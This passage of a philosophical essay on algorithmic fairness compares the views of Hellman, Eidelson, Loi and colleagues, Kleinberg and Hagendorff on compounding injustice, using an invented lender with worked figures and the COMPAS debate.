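One objection is that an employer seldom knows why a particular applicant lacks a skill. Hellman replies that people must act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason not to hold the missing skill against the applicant weakens as its link to an injustice becomes less likely.

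The idea is older than machine learning. Hellman's *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) finds it in a 1969 case where a US appeals court prohibited a seniority system that kept African American workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The company's records of each worker's years of service were presumably accurate.

### Accurate prediction as fair treatment

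Many people would say the insurer and the employer did nothing unfair, because they applied one rule to everybody and relied on true facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two philosophers with similar views. Brian Hedden holds that a score must be equally good evidence whichever group a person belongs to. Benjamin Eva holds that each group's average score should match its true rate, because he thinks it unfair to give equal scores to groups whose risks differ.

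An invented lender has income records that are correct to the dollar. Employers have long kept people in group B out of well-paid jobs. A repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs it $9,000, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 90%. In both group A and group B, people who earn at least $40,000 repay 95% of the time and people who earn less repay 85% of the time. The lender therefore approves only the higher earners.

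| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants earning $40,000 or more | 700 | 400 |
| Applicants earning less | 300 | 600 |
| Applicants who would repay | 920 | 890 |
| Share of applicants approved | 70% | 40% |
| Share of those who would repay but get no loan | 28% | 57% |

The lender meets Hedden's standard, because a predicted 95% chance of repayment means 95% in both groups. It also meets Eva's, because the groups' average scores of 92% and 89% match their true repayment rates. But a reliable payer in group B is twice as likely as one in group A to go without a loan.

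A dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, had the same structure. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its defenders pointed out that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Computer scientists then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can satisfy both standards, except in very unusual circumstances. Accuracy therefore can't settle which standard to prefer.

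Someone who holds the accuracy view can also argue that remedies belong to public policy. The lender did not underpay anyone in group B. If it lent to all 900 lower earners, it would lose an average of $500 on each, and its profit on these 2,000 applicants would fall from $550,000 to $100,000. Its owners and other borrowers would bear that loss, whereas a government could spread it over every taxpayer and also punish the employers who discriminate. Eidelson, who does not defend pure accuracy, makes the related point that helping the very worst off might do more good than relaxing an employer's standards, because the worst off seldom come close to meeting them.

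This argument is strong on who should pay. It gives weaker support to the claim that the lender has no moral reason to act in the meantime, since governments often do not correct such injustices. Public policy can also work through private decisions, as the laws on insuring abuse victims do.

The claim that accuracy amounts to fairness also faces objections. Airports search the bags of all passengers, though some pose much greater risks than others, and many people think this is fair because everyone goes through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection from Lily Hu (2025). Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score that means the same thing for one pair of groups cannot mean the same thing for all of them unless it is perfect. Suppose half of the lender's low earners in each group have paid their rent on time for two years. They repay their loans 92% of the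 time, and the other half 78%. The lender's figure of 85% was equally accurate for groups A and B, but it was too low for the people who had paid their rent on time.

### Eidelson's alternative

Eidelson agrees with Hellman that accurate decisions can be objectionable, but he objects to their future effects. His concern is what he calls patterned inequality, in which people who share a visible and socially important trait, such as race or sex, are disproportionately among the worse off.

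Such a pattern does damage that equally large inequality without the pattern would not. If race predicts skill, employers have a reason to judge by race, and people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire the skill, which makes race a stronger predictor. Where neighbours and friends mostly share a race, one person's bad luck also deprives others of contacts and opportunities. And where a group carries a stigma, the public tends to accept its hardship as normal. These harms don't depend on how the pattern arose, so the case for breaking it up would be just as strong if it had arisen without injustice.

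Imperfect prediction makes the pattern worse. A lender that knew who would repay would approve 920 people in group A and 890 in group B, so group B would get 49% of the loans. The actual lender gives group B 36%, because reliable payers in group B look more like people who default than those in group A do.

Eidelson then asks what is left of Hellman's principle once other concerns are set aside. The abuse victims in her example are already badly off, and most people think it worse to burden someone who is badly off through no fault of her own. The insurer also seems to treat abuse as just another pricing variable, which suggests that it finds the abuse acceptable. He thinks these two concerns, together with patterned inequality, explain our discomfort without appeal to a special wrong of compounding injustice.

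Eidelson tests this with the example of a state that decides which prisoners to release early. Using a history of child abuse to predict reoffending would be troubling. But the state might instead give a personality test that measures a tendency to violence, and a prisoner might do badly on it because he was abused as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson sees no extra wrong in using this test, and thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is as badly off, as responsible and as dangerous.

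His objection weakens Aliyah's case more than Amy's, since employers would want skilled workers no matter how fair the schools were. In a 2021 reply, Hellman maintained that compounding is a wrong in itself and suggested that the two of them may simply have different intuitions, as Eidelson reports.

Eidelson accepts the drawback that his account gives a refused applicant no complaint of her own, because the law protects her only as a means of changing the pattern. His account also depends on results. If relaxed mortgage rules led many Black borrowers into foreclosure, the racial pattern might get worse, and he would then favour the stricter rules.

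### Evidence that would survive in a just world

A newer proposal holds that whether it is wrong to rely on a record depends on why the record is predictive. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two systems that send police to the same minority neighbourhoods. One forecasts crime from past records, and the other responds to violent crimes that evenly spaced cameras have just filmed. Both expose innocent residents to more stops and searches, so by Hellman's principle both compound the injustice that concentrated crime there. Yet the forecasting system seems less fair than the camera system.

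They explain this with a test. Evidence passes if it would still be informative in a nearby world without the unjust parts of the mechanism that makes it informative. Camera footage passes, because a camera would still film crimes in a just city. Past crime records would lose much of their value without segregation and poverty, though they would still help identify busy stations. Failing the test is a reason for caution about using evidence to impose a burden, but an extra reason to use it to provide help, such as better street lighting.

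The paper's medical cases show how fine the distinction can be. Suppose a drug works less well in people with diabetes, which is more common in poor neighbourhoods. The drug would still work less well for them in a just world, so a doctor may take diabetes into account. Suppose instead that poor patients do badly because they can't get to follow-up appointments. Low income then fails the test, because in a just world they could get there, and the right response is to arrange transport rather than withhold the drug.

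Loi and colleagues say that ZIP codes would probably stop predicting creditworthiness in a world without segregation. Income seems different, because people with little money left after bills would presumably still miss more payments. If so, a lender may use income but should be wary of ZIP codes. But this conclusion depends on how just the imagined world is. If it had generous support for anyone who fell behind, low income might predict very little. People who disagree about what justice requires will therefore disagree about which data the lender may use.

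### Four refused borrowers

In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen offers the further view that Hellman's cases instead reflect a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off. The disagreements become clearer with an example of four people who each earn $35,000 and have an 85% chance of repaying a loan. The entries show whether the lender has a special reason to approve the loan.

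| Applicant | Accuracy view | Hellman | Lippert-Rasmussen | Eidelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, whose employers paid her less because of her race | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if such loans weaken the racial pattern |
| Nadia, of the same race, who has met little injustice and chose low-paid work | No | No | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Omar, who works part-time by choice and lost his savings to a fraudster | No | No | Yes | Only as someone badly off |
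| Sam, who earns less because of an illness | No | Perhaps | Only if such bad luck is unjust | Only as someone badly off |

Hellman says "perhaps" for Sam because she is willing to consider a similar principle for misfortune, though she is more confident about injustice. Loi and colleagues' proposed test applies to the evidence rather than the applicant, so if income passes, the test adds no special objection to any of the four refusals.

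Even if the lender has a reason to approve Ruth, it may not be strong enough to justify the loss. With an 85% chance of repayment, her loan would lose the lender $500 on average. A loan to an applicant with an 89% chance would lose only $100, so Hellman's principle is more likely to help that applicant. The lender also can't easily tell Ruth from Nadia. If it used race as evidence of past injustice, it would face the objection that correcting discrimination is itself discrimination.

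*Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* argues that, on some versions of this duty, decisions made with an algorithm's help rarely breach it. For example, a loan officer who sees only a score and knows nothing of Ruth's past might not breach it. That would be convenient for lenders, who could avoid the duty by not looking into applicants' pasts.

### Discrimination that leaves a record

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues defended algorithms on different grounds in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). In Eidelson's summary, they argued that algorithms can protect people from decision-makers' explicit and implicit biases, and that outsiders can potentially investigate an algorithm in ways they can't investigate a human mind. A loan officer may not know why she distrusted an applicant, but an auditor can run the same applications through a program twice, changing one fact the second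 time, as researchers did with CVs.

Evidence suggests that human discretion can be worse. Hellman cites another study by Kleinberg's team, which found that machine predictions could improve bail decisions while reducing racial disparities. Alex Albright found that judges who could override a risk score's recommendation were more likely to override it and impose cash bail on Black defendants than on white ones.

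The invented lender could use its program to look for a better rule. If it added rent records and approved the low earners who had always paid their rent on time, approvals would rise to 85% in group A and 70% in group B. The gap would halve, and profit would rise by $90,000. Hellman hopes for discoveries like this but doubts they will be easy to make, because discrimination at work also affects whether people can pay their rent. She thinks engineers have to search for better predictors deliberately.

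An auditor needs access, however, and Workday's lawyers have kept the plaintiffs from seeing its bias tests. Even with access, anyone who ran the program could see the 15-point gap that remains between groups A and B, but Hellman, Eidelson and the defenders of accuracy disagree about whether the lender ought to reduce it further.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that an algorithm's statistical properties reveal much about what happens to people. He wants critics to examine the organisations and politics around it. Whether other lenders use the same software may matter more to Ruth than those properties, because if they all do, one refusal leaves her unable to borrow.

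### Whether any choice could be free of values

*Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* compares AI to a mirror that reflects the patterns in its data and describes engineers who change a model's objective as trying to "warp the mirror". The comparison might suggest that leaving the objective alone keeps the mirror undistorted.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2021 that neither humans nor learning programs can avoid bias, because both rely on induction, which means drawing conclusions about new cases from old ones. Any set of past loans fits many different rules about future ones. To pick a rule, a program needs an assumption that the records don't supply, such as that similar borrowers behave alike. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) makes the technical version of this point, that a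 program with no prior assumptions could not generalise at all.

That does not show that every assumption is a moral one, since preferring simple formulas is hardly a prejudice. But someone has to decide which borrowers count as similar, and people can easily disagree about that on moral grounds.

Values are harder to avoid when the lender turns a prediction into a decision. Its cut-off of 90% came from its own gains and losses. If it also counted a benefit of $600 to each borrower who repays, a loan to someone with an 85% chance would become just worthwhile:

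0.85 × ($1,000 + $600) − 0.15 × $9,000 = $10

If it then counted a harm of $1,000 to each borrower who defaults, the total would fall to −$140 and it would refuse again. Income records contain neither figure. Leaving both out treats them as zero, which is also a judgement about how much borrowers matter.

A defender of accuracy can accept all this and still want the predictions left unchanged. In another 2018 paper, which Eidelson quotes, Kleinberg and colleagues advised decision-makers who care about a group's share of places to keep the best available predictions and change how they use them, for instance by setting different thresholds. This makes the moral choice visible, but decision-makers must still choose what to predict. A lender, for example, could predict whether borrowers will repay or whether they will end up better off.

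### Selecting records for their ethical quality

If someone has to choose the training data, they could choose it on moral grounds. Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, proposes that engineers stop using all the behavioural data they can get and instead use data from people who are especially competent at the task or morally mature. Self-driving cars would learn from careful drivers, and chatbots from edited texts. Social media feeds would learn from slow, considered reactions, and online shops from customers who care about health and the environment.

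The proposal works best when a system is meant to copy people's behaviour. A car that learns from an average driver, for example, learns some dangerous habits. The proposal helps the lender much less, because a program trained only on responsible borrowers would have few defaults to learn from. It might help a lender whose program imitates its loan officers, since some officers may judge applicants more carefully and fairly than others.

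Good behaviour is hard to recognise, and Hagendorff would infer it partly from personal traits. His list of traits that predict dangerous driving includes low income and poor mental health, and elsewhere he would give less weight to data from people with little education. He also acknowledges that injustice can affect a person's social position. Filtering by such traits could therefore exclude people because of earlier injustice, and the resulting system might serve them worse. Assessing how people actually drive would avoid some of this, but he admits that the tracking involved would violate their privacy.

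He also concedes that machine-learning practitioners would be deciding for everyone else without democratic consent. Platforms that discount clicks face a similar charge of paternalism. He answers that developers already embed values, often carelessly, in systems that millions of people use, and that it would be better to choose those values deliberately and publish the criteria. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks present practice is neutral, but a weaker one to someone who wants a say in the choice. Most people would agree that feeds should not promote extremism, as he expects, but they would disagree about whose posts are extreme.

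A legislature has a better claim to decide than a single company, because it can bind every lender and it answers to voters who would share the cost. But governments have caused some of the injustice. In the 1930s a US federal agency drew "redlining" maps that graded many Black neighbourhoods as poor risks for mortgages. Loi and colleagues cite research that links redlining to lower home ownership and property values.

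People therefore need a way to contest decisions about them, whoever made the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Vredenburgh's argument that they should know how an algorithm reached its result, so that they can correct mistakes and plan what to do next. Ruth might learn that the lender refused her because she earns $35,000. That figure is correct, so she would have to challenge the cut-off and ask why the lender counted the loan's benefit to her as zero.
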